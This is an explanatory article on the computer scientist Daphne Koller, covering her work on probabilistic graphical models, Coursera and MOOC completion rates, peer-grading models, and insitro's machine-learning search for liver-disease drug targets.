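# Daphne Koller: graphical models, Coursera and insitro

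## Education, probabilistic graphical models and the Stanford years

Daphne Koller (born in Jerusalem in 1968) is an Israeli-American computer scientist whose research helped make probability a practical tool in artificial intelligence. She joined Stanford University's computer science faculty in 1995, received a MacArthur Fellowship in 2004 and published the textbook *Probabilistic Graphical Models* with Nir Friedman in 2009. In 2012 she and her Stanford colleague Andrew Ng founded Coursera, which offers university courses online. She left Coursera in 2016 to become chief computing officer of Calico, a company that studies ageing. Since 2018 she has led insitro, a drug discovery company she founded.

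Koller earned a bachelor's degree in 1985 and a master's in 1986 from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, while still a teenager. She then went to Stanford for a doctorate under Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who works on the logic of knowledge and probability. The MacArthur Foundation's *Daphne Koller* (2004) dates the PhD to 1993, while some lists put her thesis, *From Knowledge to Belief*, under 1994. The earlier year fits better with her postdoctoral fellowship at the University of California, Berkeley, where she worked with Stuart Russell from 1993 to 1995. The discrepancy may only reflect a delay between completing the thesis and filing it. Stanford hired her as an assistant professor in 1995 and promoted her to associate professor in 2001.

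### From statistics to a belief about one patient

The thesis is about how to turn a statistic about a population into a degree of belief about an individual. A doctor may know that 80 per cent of patients with jaundice have hepatitis. Her patient Eric either has hepatitis or does not, and to choose a treatment she needs a degree of belief that he does, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The axioms of probability do not require that number to be 0.8, or even to be related to the 80 per cent. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had proposed using the frequency from the narrowest class that contains the individual and has usable statistics. That works in simple cases, but it gives no useful answer when several classes compete and none is plainly the best.

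Koller worked on a replacement with Halpern, Fahiem Bacchus and Adam Grove. The fullest account is by Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, who call it the random-worlds method. The doctor first writes down everything she knows in a formal language that can hold logical facts, rules of thumb and percentages. Next she fixes a population of N people and considers every possible world, meaning every way of settling who has jaundice, who has hepatitis and which of the N people is Eric. She strikes out the worlds that contradict her knowledge and treats those that remain as equally likely. Her degree of belief is then a ratio:

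belief in the claim = (worlds where her knowledge and the claim both hold) ÷ (worlds where her knowledge holds)

Since N is unknown, the method takes the limit of this ratio as N goes to infinity. It treats percentages as approximate, within a tolerance that it shrinks to zero after taking that limit, because an exact "80 per cent" would absurdly imply that the number of jaundiced patients is a multiple of five.

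A small example shows why the answer for Eric is 0.8. Suppose that five of ten people have jaundice and that four of those five have hepatitis. If we keep each person's conditions fixed, the possible worlds differ only in which person is Eric. The doctor knows only that Eric has jaundice, so Eric could be any of the five, and he has hepatitis in four of the five resulting worlds. Every other arrangement of the population that fits the 80 per cent figure yields about the same ratio, so the ratio over all worlds is also 0.8. The general proof likewise sorts the worlds into groups that differ only in which person the name refers to.

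Bacchus and colleagues then suppose the doctor also knows that at most 5 per cent of people in general have hepatitis, and that nearly all patients with both jaundice and a fever have it. As long as jaundice is all she knows about Eric, her belief that he has hepatitis stays at 0.8. If she learns that he has a fever and is tall, it rises to 1. Only the fever changes her belief, although the method has no rule for separating relevant facts from irrelevant ones. The preference for the narrower class, which Reichenbach had to lay down as a principle, follows here from counting.

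The random-worlds method has drawbacks, which Bacchus and colleagues openly acknowledge. Its results depend on the choice of vocabulary. If the only property in the vocabulary is "white", the belief that some object is white is 1/2. If the non-white things are divided into red and blue, it falls to 1/3, though nobody has learned anything about the object. Halpern and Koller showed in 1995 that essentially every interesting method of reasoning beyond strict deduction depends on vocabulary in some such way. Learning from samples is a more serious problem in practice. If 90 per cent of the birds in a sample fly, and this is written down in the most obvious way, the belief that a bird outside the sample flies remains 1/2, because the method treats the sample and the rest as unrelated populations. Computing these beliefs in full generality is also harder than deciding whether a formula of first-order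 logic is valid, which no algorithm can do for every formula.

### Graphical models and the student network

Koller's later research still aimed to combine general knowledge with probability, but it took the probabilities from a different source. In a graphical model, a person or a learning algorithm decides which quantities are directly related, and experts or data supply the probabilities.

Such models make it practical to work with probabilities over many quantities. A full description of n yes-or-no quantities gives a probability to each combination of their values, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 free numbers, or more than a billion for 30 quantities. In *The Bayesian Network Representation*, a chapter of their textbook, Koller and Friedman (2009) write that no expert could supply so many numbers and no realistic data set would be enough to estimate them. They regard this as the main barrier that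 had kept probability out of expert systems, 1980s programs meant to replace or assist a specialist.

A probabilistic graphical model is a graph whose nodes are uncertain quantities and whose edges show direct dependencies between them, so that a large joint probability distribution splits into small factors. In a Bayesian network the edges are arrows, no chain of arrows leads back to its start, and each node has a table of its probabilities given its parents, the nodes with arrows pointing to it. The factors can be small because some quantities are conditionally independent, meaning that once a third is known, learning one gives no more information about the other. Each node in a Bayesian network is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Koller and Friedman prove that a probability distribution meets this condition for a given graph exactly when it equals the product of the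 graph's tables.

Their running example has five quantities. A course is easy (probability 0.6) or hard (0.4). A student has high intelligence (0.3) or low (0.7). The student's grade in the course depends on both. The score on the SAT, the American college entrance test, depends only on intelligence: it is high with probability 0.8 for a student of high intelligence and 0.05 for one of low intelligence. Finally, an absent-minded professor writes a recommendation letter after looking only at the grade. The letter is strong with probability 0.9 after an A, 0.6 after a B and 0.01 after a C. The grades have the largest table:

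| Intelligence and course | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, easy | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Low, hard | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| High, easy | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| High, hard | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

With three possible grades and two values for everything else, there are 48 combinations. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, a full table needs 47 free numbers. The network needs 15: one for difficulty, one for intelligence, eight for the grade (two in each row above, because the third follows), two for the SAT score and three for the letter. The gap widens quickly as models grow. With 30 yes-or-no quantities and at most three parents each, a network needs fewer than 240 numbers, while a full table needs about a billion.

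Any entry of the full table is now a product of five factors, one for each quantity:

joint probability = P(intelligence) × P(difficulty) × P(grade, given both) × P(SAT score, given intelligence) × P(letter, given grade)

The probability that a student is highly intelligent, takes an easy course, gets a B, has a high SAT score and receives a weak letter is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.08 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.004608, or about one in 217.

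Such calculations are useful in practice because they can be run backwards, from evidence to cause. A recruiter who knows nothing about a student called George gives him a 30 per cent chance of high intelligence, then learns that he got a C. Of 1,000 such students, 300 have high intelligence, and their chance of a C, averaged over easy and hard courses, is 0.092, which gives 27.6 students. For the other 700 the chance is 0.46, which gives 322. George's chance of high intelligence therefore falls to 27.6 out of 349.6, or 7.9 per cent. A high SAT score raises it to 57.8 per cent, because students of low intelligence rarely get one.

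The same SAT score should also make the recruiter think the course is more likely to be hard. The C had already raised that probability from 40 to 62.9 per cent, and the SAT score raises it to about 76 per cent. No arrow joins the score to the course's difficulty, but if George is bright, a hard course is the only other explanation available for his C. Koller and Friedman use the term intercausal reasoning for cases where learning about one cause of an outcome makes another more or less likely. Doctors reason this way when a diagnosis of flu makes them less worried about glandular fever.

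Building such a network by hand was laborious. Koller and Friedman describe Pathfinder, a system that David Heckerman and colleagues built to help pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes, with more than sixty diseases and around a hundred features. Defining the structure of its fourth version took about 35 hours, and the probabilities took another 40. In early versions, the expert had mistakenly given probability zero to some findings that were only very unlikely, so when a patient showed one of them, the system ruled out the correct disease regardless of any further evidence. Learning the probabilities, and sometimes the structure, from data became a large part of the field and of Koller's own work. She taught the subject at Stanford and later in an online course on Coursera.

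### How a Bayesian network differs from its neighbours

An undirected graphical model, or Markov network, has edges without arrows. It suits cases in which influence has no natural direction, such as neighbouring pixels in an image that tend to belong to the same object. Its factors are scores for how well values fit together, unlike the table entries in a Bayesian network, which are already probabilities. Turning the scores into probabilities requires dividing by a total over all possible combinations of values, which can take a great deal of computation.

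The arrows do not necessarily represent causes. For two quantities X and Y, an arrow from X to Y can represent exactly the same distributions as an arrow from Y to X, so data on how the two vary together cannot determine the arrow's direction. Koller and Friedman recommend drawing arrows from causes to effects, mainly because the resulting graphs tend to have fewer edges. A car insurer, for example, infers bad driving from past accidents and could draw the arrow in that direction, but under this recommendation it would draw the arrow from bad driving to accidents, because bad driving causes accidents.

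A causal model also predicts what would happen if someone intervened to change a quantity. For a bright student in a hard course, seeing a strong letter raises the probability of an A from 0.5 to 0.712. If the student forges the letter, the probability should stay at 0.5. The probability tables alone do not distinguish these two situations. To calculate the effect of the forgery, one has to assume that the arrows are causal and remove the arrow into the letter. The difference matters in medicine because a treatment is an intervention, and when a molecule is correlated with a disease, either could be causing the other.

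The student network only superficially resembles an artificial neural network, which is also a graph with numbers attached. Each node of the student network stands for something a person can name, and an expert could dispute each entry in its tables. The units inside a neural network usually have no such meaning, and training adjusts the strengths of their connections until the outputs fit the examples. The student network can also answer a question about any of its five quantities given any of the others, whereas a neural network trained to predict letters from grades can make only that prediction.

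Despite that flexibility, graphical models lost their central place in machine learning. In 2012 a deep neural network, one with many layers, won the leading image recognition contest by a wide margin, and over the following years such networks became the dominant method in speech and language as well. Koller and Friedman's own advice on building models partly explains why. They count choosing the variables among the hardest tasks, and they warn that adding edges can make a network impractical to use. Nobody can specify the right variables in advance for an image of a million pixels, whereas deep networks learn their own. Graphical models remain useful where data are scarce, where experts know the structure, or where users need to see how a conclusion was reached. Some of their mathematics is also still used in deep learning, for instance in networks that learn hidden variables by approximate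 probabilistic inference.

### Databases, yeast genes and premature babies

A plain Bayesian network describes a fixed set of quantities, so adding a second student to the student network would require a second copy of most of it. The random-worlds language could describe any number of individuals and the relations between them. Koller's best-known technical contribution closed much of this gap. She first showed how to build large networks from reusable parts, an approach she and her colleagues called object-oriented Bayesian networks. She then developed probabilistic relational models, which combine logical and statistical descriptions. In such a model, a single rule for how a grade depends on the student and the course applies to every enrolment in a university's database. Many low grades in one course are then evidence that the course is hard, so a low grade in it counts less against the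 student.

Biology was a natural place to try these ideas because conditional independence often holds there. For example, once you know both parents' genes, knowing the grandparents' genes doesn't help you predict the child's. Gene regulation, the process by which some genes switch others on and off, is harder to model. A cell has thousands of genes, but an experimenter may have only a few hundred measurements of each, far too few to fit a separate probability table for every gene. Segal, Pe'er and colleagues (2005) defined module networks, which need less data because they group variables into modules whose members all have the same parent variables and the same probability table. Module networks predicted new gene expression data and stock prices better than ordinary Bayesian networks did.

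In 2003, Koller, her doctoral student Eran Segal, Friedman and several biologists tested the procedure on baker's yeast. They used the activity of 2,355 genes in 173 measurements, taken mostly while the yeast was under stress, and a list of 466 genes that might act as regulators. The algorithm alternated between assigning genes to modules and searching, for each module, for a small decision tree of regulators that accounted for the module's activity, for example "high when regulator A is active, unless regulator B is active too". It produced 50 modules. The genes in 46 of them had clearly related functions, and 30 contained genes that biologists already knew were controlled by a predicted regulator.

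The team also tested some of the model's predictions in the laboratory, since a successful prediction is stronger evidence than agreement with existing knowledge. They chose three supposed regulators of largely unknown function and grew yeast strains that each lacked one of them under the conditions in which the model predicted that the missing gene would matter. They moved one strain from 25 to 37 °C, for instance. In all three cases, the module with the strongest excess of disturbed genes was one that the model had assigned to the missing regulator. Between 25 and 30 per cent of the genes in those modules changed their activity significantly. These results support the three predictions well, but most of the others went untested.

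The procedure could also miss regulators, because it detected them only if their own genes became more or less active, and cells control many regulators by chemically changing the finished protein. It listed one enzyme, Tpk1, as switching a group of genes on, although biologists knew it as a repressor. The researchers attributed the reversal to a feedback loop. The distinction between a Bayesian network and a causal model mattered here because the network could identify a statistical link, but only an experiment could determine what the link meant.

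PhysiScore, published in 2010, uses statistical learning to estimate how likely a premature baby is to develop serious illness. Suchi Saria led the work as part of her doctoral thesis, Healthcare IT News reported in *Electronic tool accurately assesses disease risk for preterm infants*. The study covered 138 infants. Stanford Children's Health (2010) named Koller and the neonatologist Anna Penn as the study's senior authors. The score combines several physiological signals that intensive care units already record, so it needs no extra needles or tests. Saria told VOA News that, with data from the first few hours of life, its performance was over 90 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for the Apgar score, the quick check that staff make on a newborn minutes after birth.

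The margin is large, but all 138 babies came from one California hospital. That is too few to show how well the score would work at other hospitals, where monitoring equipment, patients and treatment differ. A better forecast also makes babies healthier only if doctors can do something useful with the warning.

### Honours

The MacArthur Foundation gave Koller a fellowship in 2004 for this research, and singled out the object-oriented networks, the probabilistic relational models and the yeast study. The foundation said her work bridged a long-standing divide in AI between programs that represent knowledge explicitly and programs that sort data by their statistical properties.

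In April 2008 Koller became the first recipient of the $150,000 ACM-Infosys Foundation Award, chiefly for combining relational logic with probability. The Association for Computing Machinery, which grants the award, now calls it the ACM Prize in Computing. Some sources date her award to 2007 and others to 2008, because the association dates its prizes by the year they are for and announces them the following spring. The US National Academy of Engineering elected her in 2011 for contributions to probabilistic models and their uses in robotics, vision and biology. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected her in 2014, and the National Academy of Sciences in 2023.

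## Coursera and the case for online university courses

Coursera grew out of an experiment in autumn 2011, when Stanford offered three computer science courses free online to anyone. Andrew Ng taught machine learning, Jennifer Widom taught databases, and Sebastian Thrun and Peter Norvig taught an introduction to artificial intelligence. *Origins of the Modern MOOC (xMOOC)* reports that each course drew about 100,000 people or more. The AI course was the largest, with 160,000 people enrolled and 23,000 finishing, according to Scientific American's *Massive Open Online Courses, aka MOOCs, Transform Higher Education and Science*. Ng had already put recordings of Stanford lectures online, and Koller had been working since 2009 on an online system for her campus classes.

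Koller and Ng opened Coursera's website in February 2012. In May, the journalist Thomas Friedman's column *Come the Revolution* described a launch with 40 courses from Stanford, Princeton, Michigan and the University of Pennsylvania. Koller told him that the universities would produce and own the courses and Coursera would host them. The lectures were free, and a certificate of completion would cost less than $100. According to Coursera's *Leadership* page, Koller and Ng ran the company as co-chief executives until 2014. Ng then went to the Chinese search company Baidu. Rick Levin, a former president of Yale, became chief executive, and Koller became president.

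A MOOC, or massive open online course, is an internet course that anyone may join, often with tens of thousands of others. MOOCs are older than Coursera. McGill University's *A Brief History of MOOCs* describes an earlier one at the University of Manitoba, with 25 students on campus and 2,300 online, of a type built around discussion among participants. Universities had also published recorded lectures for years. In her 2012 TED talk, *What we're learning from online education*, Koller said that the Stanford courses differed from these because they were real courses. They had a fixed start date, weekly homework, deadlines, marks and a certificate.

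Lecturers also split the hour-long lecture into units of 8 to 12 minutes, each on one idea. Every few minutes the video stopped and the student had to answer a question. Software marked multiple-choice questions, mathematical derivations, financial models and computer programs, and fellow students marked the work that software could not. Large classes made shared mistakes easier to spot. Two students giving the same wrong answer in a class of 100 would have escaped notice, but on one of Ng's assignments 2,000 students did so. Ng's team traced the misconception and wrote a message explaining it to anyone who made the same mistake.

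### The argument of the TED talk

Koller began with the shortage of university places. In January 2012 the University of Johannesburg had a few places left after its normal admissions, and thousands of people queued overnight to apply. When the gates opened, a stampede injured 20 people and killed a woman who was trying to get her son a place. In the United States the obstacle was price. Koller said tuition had risen by 559 per cent since 1985, almost twice as fast as the cost of health care.

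She added that only a little over half of recent American graduates had jobs that required a degree. In *The Online Revolution*, the slides for a version of the talk, Koller and Ng put the shares at 55.6 per cent in such jobs, 22 per cent in other jobs and 22.4 per cent not working. These figures come from 2011, when the American economy was still weak, so they reflect a shortage of jobs as well as any failing of the universities. Koller said the problem did not apply to graduates of the top institutions. This seems to support sharing those institutions' courses, but a free online course does not select its students or award a degree that employers recognise, as top universities do.

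Koller also argued that students need to practise, to find out at once whether they are right, and to master each topic before they go on to the next, and that lectures are bad at all of this. Online, every student has to answer the questions. When she asked one in class, she joked, 80 per cent of the students were still writing down her last remark, 15 per cent were on Facebook, and someone in the front row answered before the rest had noticed the question.

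The last premise was that software makes such teaching cheap, because a computer can replay a video or re-mark an exercise at almost no extra cost. Ng's campus class took 400 students at a time, so he would have needed 250 years to teach as many as had signed up online. Koller still saw a role for universities. She wanted them to move lectures online and use the classroom for discussion and problem-solving.

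### Bloom's two standard deviations

Koller cited the educational researcher Benjamin Bloom to show how much students stood to gain. In 1984 he compared pupils in ordinary lessons with pupils who had to master each topic before moving on, and with pupils who had a tutor. On average, the mastery class scored one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread, above the ordinary class, and the tutored pupils scored two above it. If scores follow a bell curve, that means about 98 per cent of tutored pupils did better than the median pupil in the ordinary class. Bloom called this the "2 sigma problem", because no society can afford a tutor for everyone. Koller suggested that a computer or smartphone might close much of the gap.

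Later studies found much smaller effects. Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review found that human tutoring had an average benefit of 0.79 standard deviations. A 2020 review of 96 randomised trials by Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan found a benefit of 0.37 standard deviations from tutoring programmes for schoolchildren. By Koller's measure, about 79 per cent of tutored pupils would score above the ordinary median with VanLehn's estimate and 64 per cent with the 2020 estimate, instead of 98 per cent. Bloom had relied on short experiments by two of his doctoral students. Their tutored pupils had to score 90 per cent on a topic before moving on, while the mastery class needed only 80, so the tutors alone may not explain the difference.

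In VanLehn's review, software that followed each step of a student's working improved learning by 0.76 standard deviations, almost as much as a human tutor did. Software that judged only final answers improved it by about 0.31, and many of Coursera's early exercises were closer to this simpler kind. These results support a weaker form of Koller's premise that software can teach well and cheaply, though 2 sigma was never a realistic target.

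### Correcting the marks that students give each other

Essays and designs were the hardest work to mark at this scale. In a Coursera course on human–computer interaction, taught by Scott Klemmer of Stanford, students worked on a website design. Each student marked five submissions and received the median of the marks given by four classmates. An earlier study of the course estimated that 43 per cent of submissions got a mark more than 10 percentage points away from the one staff would have given.

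Piech, Do and colleagues (2013), in *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs*, set out to do better with a probabilistic graphical model. Koller and Ng were among the authors. The model rests on a simple equation:

mark given = true score of the work + marker's bias + random error

A marker's bias is her habit of marking high or low, and her reliability determines how large her random errors tend to be. Nobody observes the true score, the bias or the reliability, so the researchers start with broad assumptions, such as that true scores cluster around a class average and that biases average out to zero. They then use the marks to estimate all three.

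Suppose four classmates give a design 68, 70, 72 and 84. The median is 71. If their other marking suggests that the first three are harsh by 6, 5 and 4 points and the last is generous by 4, the corrected marks are 74, 75, 76 and 80, with an average of about 76. The full model makes smaller corrections, because it has only a few marks from each person and keeps uncertain estimates closer to its starting assumptions. This is intercausal reasoning, as with George's C, because evidence that a marker is harsh makes poor work a less likely explanation for a low mark.

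Estimating a marker's bias requires the true scores of the work she marked, but estimating those scores requires the biases of everyone else who marked it. To handle this, Piech and colleagues used Gibbs sampling, which starts from guesses and repeatedly redraws each unknown quantity at random, favouring values that fit the marks and the current guesses for the others. They ran 800 rounds, discarded the first 80 and averaged the rest. In their most accurate version, a marker's reliability also depended on her own score, since students who did well tended to mark more consistently.

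The data came from two runs of the course, with 7,240 students, 13,972 submissions and 63,199 marks. The researchers developed the model on the first run and kept the second for testing. For each assignment, about 160 students had marked each of a few submissions. For each of these submissions, they repeatedly drew four marks, estimated a score from them and compared it with the average of all the submission's marks.

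| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Error using the median, in percentage points | 7.95 | 6.43 |
| Error using the best model | 5.30 | 4.73 |
| Estimates within 10 points, using the median | 81% | 88% |
| Estimates within 10 points, using the best model | 95% | 97% |

The model cut the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, by 33 per cent in the first run and 26 per cent in the second. (Piech and colleagues give the second figure as 31 per cent, but their own numbers yield 26.) Correcting for graders' bias alone produced 95 per cent of the first gain. Accounting for their reliability added little, because four or five marks are too few to show how erratic a grader is. Even after all the marks were in, the model's estimate of the true score remained uncertain for 54 per cent of students.

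The gain is real, but it is a gain in agreement with other students. If the whole class is too generous to a certain kind of design, the model's estimates will be too generous as well, because the model is built on the assumption that biases cancel out. *Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures* (2015) used a stricter test at the University of Hamburg, where teaching assistants marked the same homework as the students. None of the statistical methods tried there beat the plain average of the students' marks. The Hamburg class was far smaller and had different exercises, so the result doesn't refute Koller's team, but it suggests that their improvement may not carry over to other courses.

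### Who enrolled and who finished

Koller's case for online courses started from people who could not get into a university or could not afford one, but most of Coursera's early students had already been to one. In 2013 Gayle Christensen and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed nearly 35,000 people taking the university's Coursera courses, and about four in five had a bachelor's degree or higher. People who answer surveys may be better educated than the rest. Koller said in TED's *Why 259,969 people taking the same class at the same time* (2014) that Coursera had more than six million students by January 2014. If the share without a degree was similar across the platform, that would mean over a million people, though some of them would have been students already working towards one.

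Few of those who enrolled in Coursera's early courses finished them. Koller, Ng, Chuong Do and Zhenghao Chen published the figures in 2013 in *Retention and Intention in Massive Open Online Courses*, an article in EDUCAUSE Review. A typical Coursera course in 2012 enrolled 40,000 to 60,000 people, of whom 50 to 60 per cent came back for the first lecture. In courses with programming or peer-marked assignments, 15 to 20 per cent of those viewers submitted one, and about 45 per cent of that group completed the course. Overall, roughly 5 per cent of those who signed up earned a certificate.

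Koller and her co-authors replied that the completion rate was the wrong measure. Signing up was free and often just a way to look around, so they argued that a course should be judged against what its students meant to do. About twice as many people watched at least 90 per cent of the lectures as earned a certificate, yet viewers without a certificate counted as failures. Students who left a free course also lost only time, while dropping out of an American college could mean losing thousands of dollars as well.

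Their evidence on intentions came from single courses. In a Stanford writing course, 63 per cent of survey respondents planned to earn the certificate, and 24 per cent of these did so, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of everyone else. In a nutrition course, 74 per cent of students who paid for a verified certificate finished, compared with 9 per cent of the others. But students decided whether to pay in the second or third week, when many of the less committed had already left. Among students who said in a later survey that they strongly intended to finish, 96 per cent of those who paid did so, compared with 84 per cent of those who did not pay.

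Reich (2014) tested the argument on nine courses from HarvardX, Harvard's programme on the edX platform. Of the 290,606 people who registered, 5 per cent earned a certificate. When they started, 79,525 of them answered a survey, and 56 per cent of those respondents said they intended to earn one. On average across the courses, 22 per cent of those who intended to earn a certificate did so, compared with 6 per cent of those who planned only to browse. Among those who intended to earn one, the rate ranged from 9 to 36 per cent depending on the course, and half had stopped by about a third of the way through.

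Students' intentions therefore matter a great deal, as Koller and her colleagues said, and the 5 per cent figure is misleading on its own. But nearly four in five of the people who meant to finish did not, and the true share may be higher, since keen students are more likely to answer surveys. This dropout rate also weakens the comparison with Bloom, whose pupils were in school and had to attend. Requiring students to master each topic does not help those who leave when they get stuck. Completion rates also did not improve as providers gained experience. Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente reported in 2019 that only about 3 per cent of participants in Harvard's and MIT's edX courses had finished in the most recent year.

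### Coursera's later course

TIME put Koller and Ng on its list of the 100 most influential people in 2013. Many biographies, including the one on Coursera's site, say she was listed in 2012. But TIME's *Daphne Koller and Andrew Ng* (2013), a page from the readers' poll that March, shows the pair as candidates for a list due on 18 April.

Koller announced on 17 August 2016 that she was leaving for Calico, but she stayed on as co-chair of Coursera's board with Ng. Coursera then had more than 1,300 courses and 20 million registered users, according to McNeal (2016), in *Daphne Koller Bids Farewell to Coursera, Hello to Calico*. The company was already moving away from single free courses. It sold series of courses in fields such as data science, and Hill (2016), in *Coursera*, described a turn towards training for companies. Coursera listed its shares in New York in 2021.

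On 11 May 2026 Coursera completed its combination with Udemy, a marketplace where independent teachers sell courses. Third-quarter revenue was $377 million, 94 per cent more than a year earlier, but Edgeman (2026), in *Coursera Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, attributes the rise to the inclusion of Udemy and reports that consumer demand fell short of the company's ambitions. Walen (2026), in *Coursera Q2 Earnings Call Highlights*, noted that second-quarter revenue fell by 1 per cent when Udemy's sales were included in both periods. According to StockStory's *Coursera’s (NYSE:COUR) Q2 CY2026* (2026), Coursera expected revenue of about $1.23 billion for 2026. In November Coursera announced it would cut about 10 per cent of its staff worldwide, according to Eastmoney's *Coursera将裁减约10%的全球员工* (2026).

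Koller returned to online teaching in 2020 as a co-founder of Engageli, which makes software for live classes. Students sit in small groups at virtual tables, where they can talk and work together while the teacher addresses the whole room.

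## Calico, insitro and machine learning for finding drug targets

Koller became chief computing officer of Calico in 2016. Google had set up the company in 2013 to study the biology of ageing, and it now belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. There she returned to biomedical data, which she had used at Stanford in her work on module networks and PhysiScore. In 2018 she left Calico and founded insitro in South San Francisco. The name combines *in silico* (by computer) and *in vitro* (in laboratory glassware).

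She founded a company at that point mainly because the data had improved. When she first applied AI to biology, around 2000, there was too little data, and much of it did not suit her questions, according to Stanford HAI's *How Machine Learning is Transforming Drug Discovery* (2020). By 2018 biologists could edit genes in human cells and photograph the results in bulk, and large health studies had collected DNA from hundreds of thousands of people.

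She also thought the drug industry was using its money badly. Only about one drug candidate in 20 reaches the market. Some turn out to be unsafe and others make no commercial sense, but many are efficacy failures, dropped because they do not help patients enough. One common cause is a poor choice of drug target, the molecule in the body, usually a protein, on which the drug acts. A drug can act on its target exactly as intended and still fail because the target has little to do with the disease. In a 2026 essay quoted by insitro, Koller compares this to making "better keys" for the "wrong locks".

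### From patients to cells to a molecule

insitro's search for a target starts with genetic data, scans, blood tests and medical records from large groups of people. These provide phenotypes, the measurable traits of a person or a cell. Researchers look for places in the genome where people with more of a harmful trait tend to differ from people with less of it. A disease cannot change the genes a person inherited, so genetic data give better evidence about causes than blood tests do, although they often leave open which gene is responsible and in which organ it acts.

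Biologists then grow human cells of a relevant type. They use CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to introduce disease variants or switch genes off, and then stain, photograph and measure the cells. A machine learning model turns each photograph into a list of numbers, with similar lists for cells that look alike. The lists for healthy and diseased cells form two groups, and the difference between the groups describes the disease in a form a computer can use.

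The next step is to switch off other genes in the diseased cells and see which edits make them look healthier. In its simplest form, the score for an edit is:

recovery = (change towards the healthy state) ÷ (distance between the diseased and healthy states)

Suppose diseased liver cells contain 80 fat droplets on average and healthy ones 30. An edit that lowers the average to 45 gets a score of (80 − 45) ÷ (80 − 30) = 0.7. A single measurement can mislead, because a dying cell may also lose its fat. With hundreds of measurements, researchers can see whether an edit restores the whole cell or only removes one symptom.

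Finally, chemists design a molecule that has the same effect on the target as the edit. It may be a conventional small molecule, an antibody or a small interfering RNA (siRNA), a short piece of genetic material that makes a cell destroy the RNA copies it makes of one gene.

Many AI drug companies concentrate on this last step. Their software starts from a known target, proposes molecules that should bind to it, and predicts how the body will absorb them and whether they will be toxic. insitro does some of this work too. In September 2025 it agreed with the drug company Eli Lilly to build models that predict how small molecules behave in the body, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) announced. Better chemistry saves time and money on any project, but it cannot make a drug work if the drug is aimed at the wrong protein. Choosing better targets could therefore be worth more, but it is much harder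 to check. A designer can test within weeks whether a molecule binds, while only a trial in patients can show whether the target was right.

### Estimating liver fat without a liver scan

insitro's lead programme began with metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease (MASLD), in which fat makes up more than 5.5 per cent of the liver. In some patients it progresses to steatohepatitis (MASH), with inflammation and scarring that can end in liver failure. MASLD affects about a third of people worldwide, but geneticists had found only about 15 regions of the genome that were reliably linked to it.

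One reason is that doctors miss most cases. UK Biobank, a study of about half a million British volunteers, had MRI measurements of liver fat for 23,658 of the people in insitro's analysis. Of these, 5,725 had MASLD by the 5.5 per cent threshold, but only 430 had a diagnosis. A genetic study based on diagnoses would count most of the patients as healthy, and scanning everyone would cost too much.

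Somineni, Mukherjee, Koller and colleagues estimated liver fat from cheaper data instead in *Machine learning across multiple imaging and biomarker modalities in the UK Biobank*, which insitro posted in January 2024. They trained models on people who had had the MRI scan and applied them to people who had not. One model used the whole-body X-ray scans that doctors take to measure bone density, another used 188 substances in the blood, and a third used 37 routine blood and body measurements. To check that the X-ray model relied on the liver, they hid parts of the images, and its accuracy fell by more than 40 per cent whenever the liver was hidden.

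They then tested nearly 11 million genetic variants for a link with each estimate. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in MRI-measured liver fat that an estimate explains.

| Source of the liver fat figure | People | R² | People × R² | Regions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 23,658 | 1 | 23,658 | 7 |
| X-ray body scan | 46,461 | 0.64 | 29,700 | 15 |
| Blood substances | 82,138 | 0.34 | 27,900 | 55 |
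| Routine measurements | 262,927 | 0.37 | 97,300 | 314 |

The four searches show that measuring many people roughly can reveal more than measuring a few precisely. The three estimates together led to 321 regions, 312 of them new. Nearly all came from routine measurements, and only 15 came from the X-ray scans.

The fourth column helps to judge how many of these regions concern liver fat. If a variant affects the blood only through liver fat, the strength of the evidence for it grows roughly in proportion to the number of people times R². By that rule, the blood substances should have revealed about as many regions as the X-ray scans, but they revealed almost four times as many. This is probably because some variants change blood fats, and therefore the estimate, without affecting the liver. For APOE and PNPLA3, two of the best-known liver fat genes, the estimate from blood substances even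 gave the wrong direction of effect.

Somineni and colleagues tested for this problem in several ways. Leaving out any one routine measurement, or any cluster of related ones, barely changed the results. They also looked up their new regions in a separate study of 9,491 diagnosed patients. Of the 196 new regions from routine measurements that they could check, 153 (78 per cent) had an effect in the same direction on the diagnosed disease, compared with the half expected by chance. The agreement was weaker for regions that only the routine measurements supported, at 25 out of 39. Chance alone would produce at least that many matches about one time in 18.

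Most of the new regions are therefore probably relevant to the disease, but any single one might not be. All the participants in the genetic analysis were of white British ancestry, so some of the links may not hold in other populations.

### From a genetic signal to a drug candidate

A later version of the analysis raised the number of regions to 480, according to insitro's *Revealing MASLD's genetic architecture* (2025). The company chose the gene with the strongest genetic signal, IRS1, whose protein relays insulin's signal inside cells, which, among other things, makes the liver turn sugar into fat. Human liver cells stored less fat when insitro's biologists knocked out IRS1 and more when they made the gene more active. The drug candidate, CTRO-1013, is an siRNA that silences IRS1 in the liver.

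The human data seem to conflict with this approach, because people with more damaging variants of IRS1 have more liver fat, while CTRO-1013 is supposed to remove fat by suppressing the same gene. The most plausible explanation is that an inherited variant also weakens insulin's action in muscle and fat tissue, and some of the sugar and fat that these tissues fail to take up ends up in the liver. A drug that acts only in the liver would avoid this. The explanation makes biological sense, but it means the genetic data show only that IRS1 matters for liver fat. The evidence that suppressing it would help comes from cells and animals.

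This weakens insitro's general argument for its programmes. Targets with support from human genetics have been two to four times more likely to lead to an approved drug, as insitro (2026) pointed out when it appointed a new chief medical officer. But that support is most convincing when people who inherit a weakened gene are healthier, because a drug that blocks the gene then mimics the inherited change. For example, geneticists at the drug company Regeneron and their colleagues reported in 2022 that people with a damaged copy of CIDEB, another liver gene, have less liver disease.

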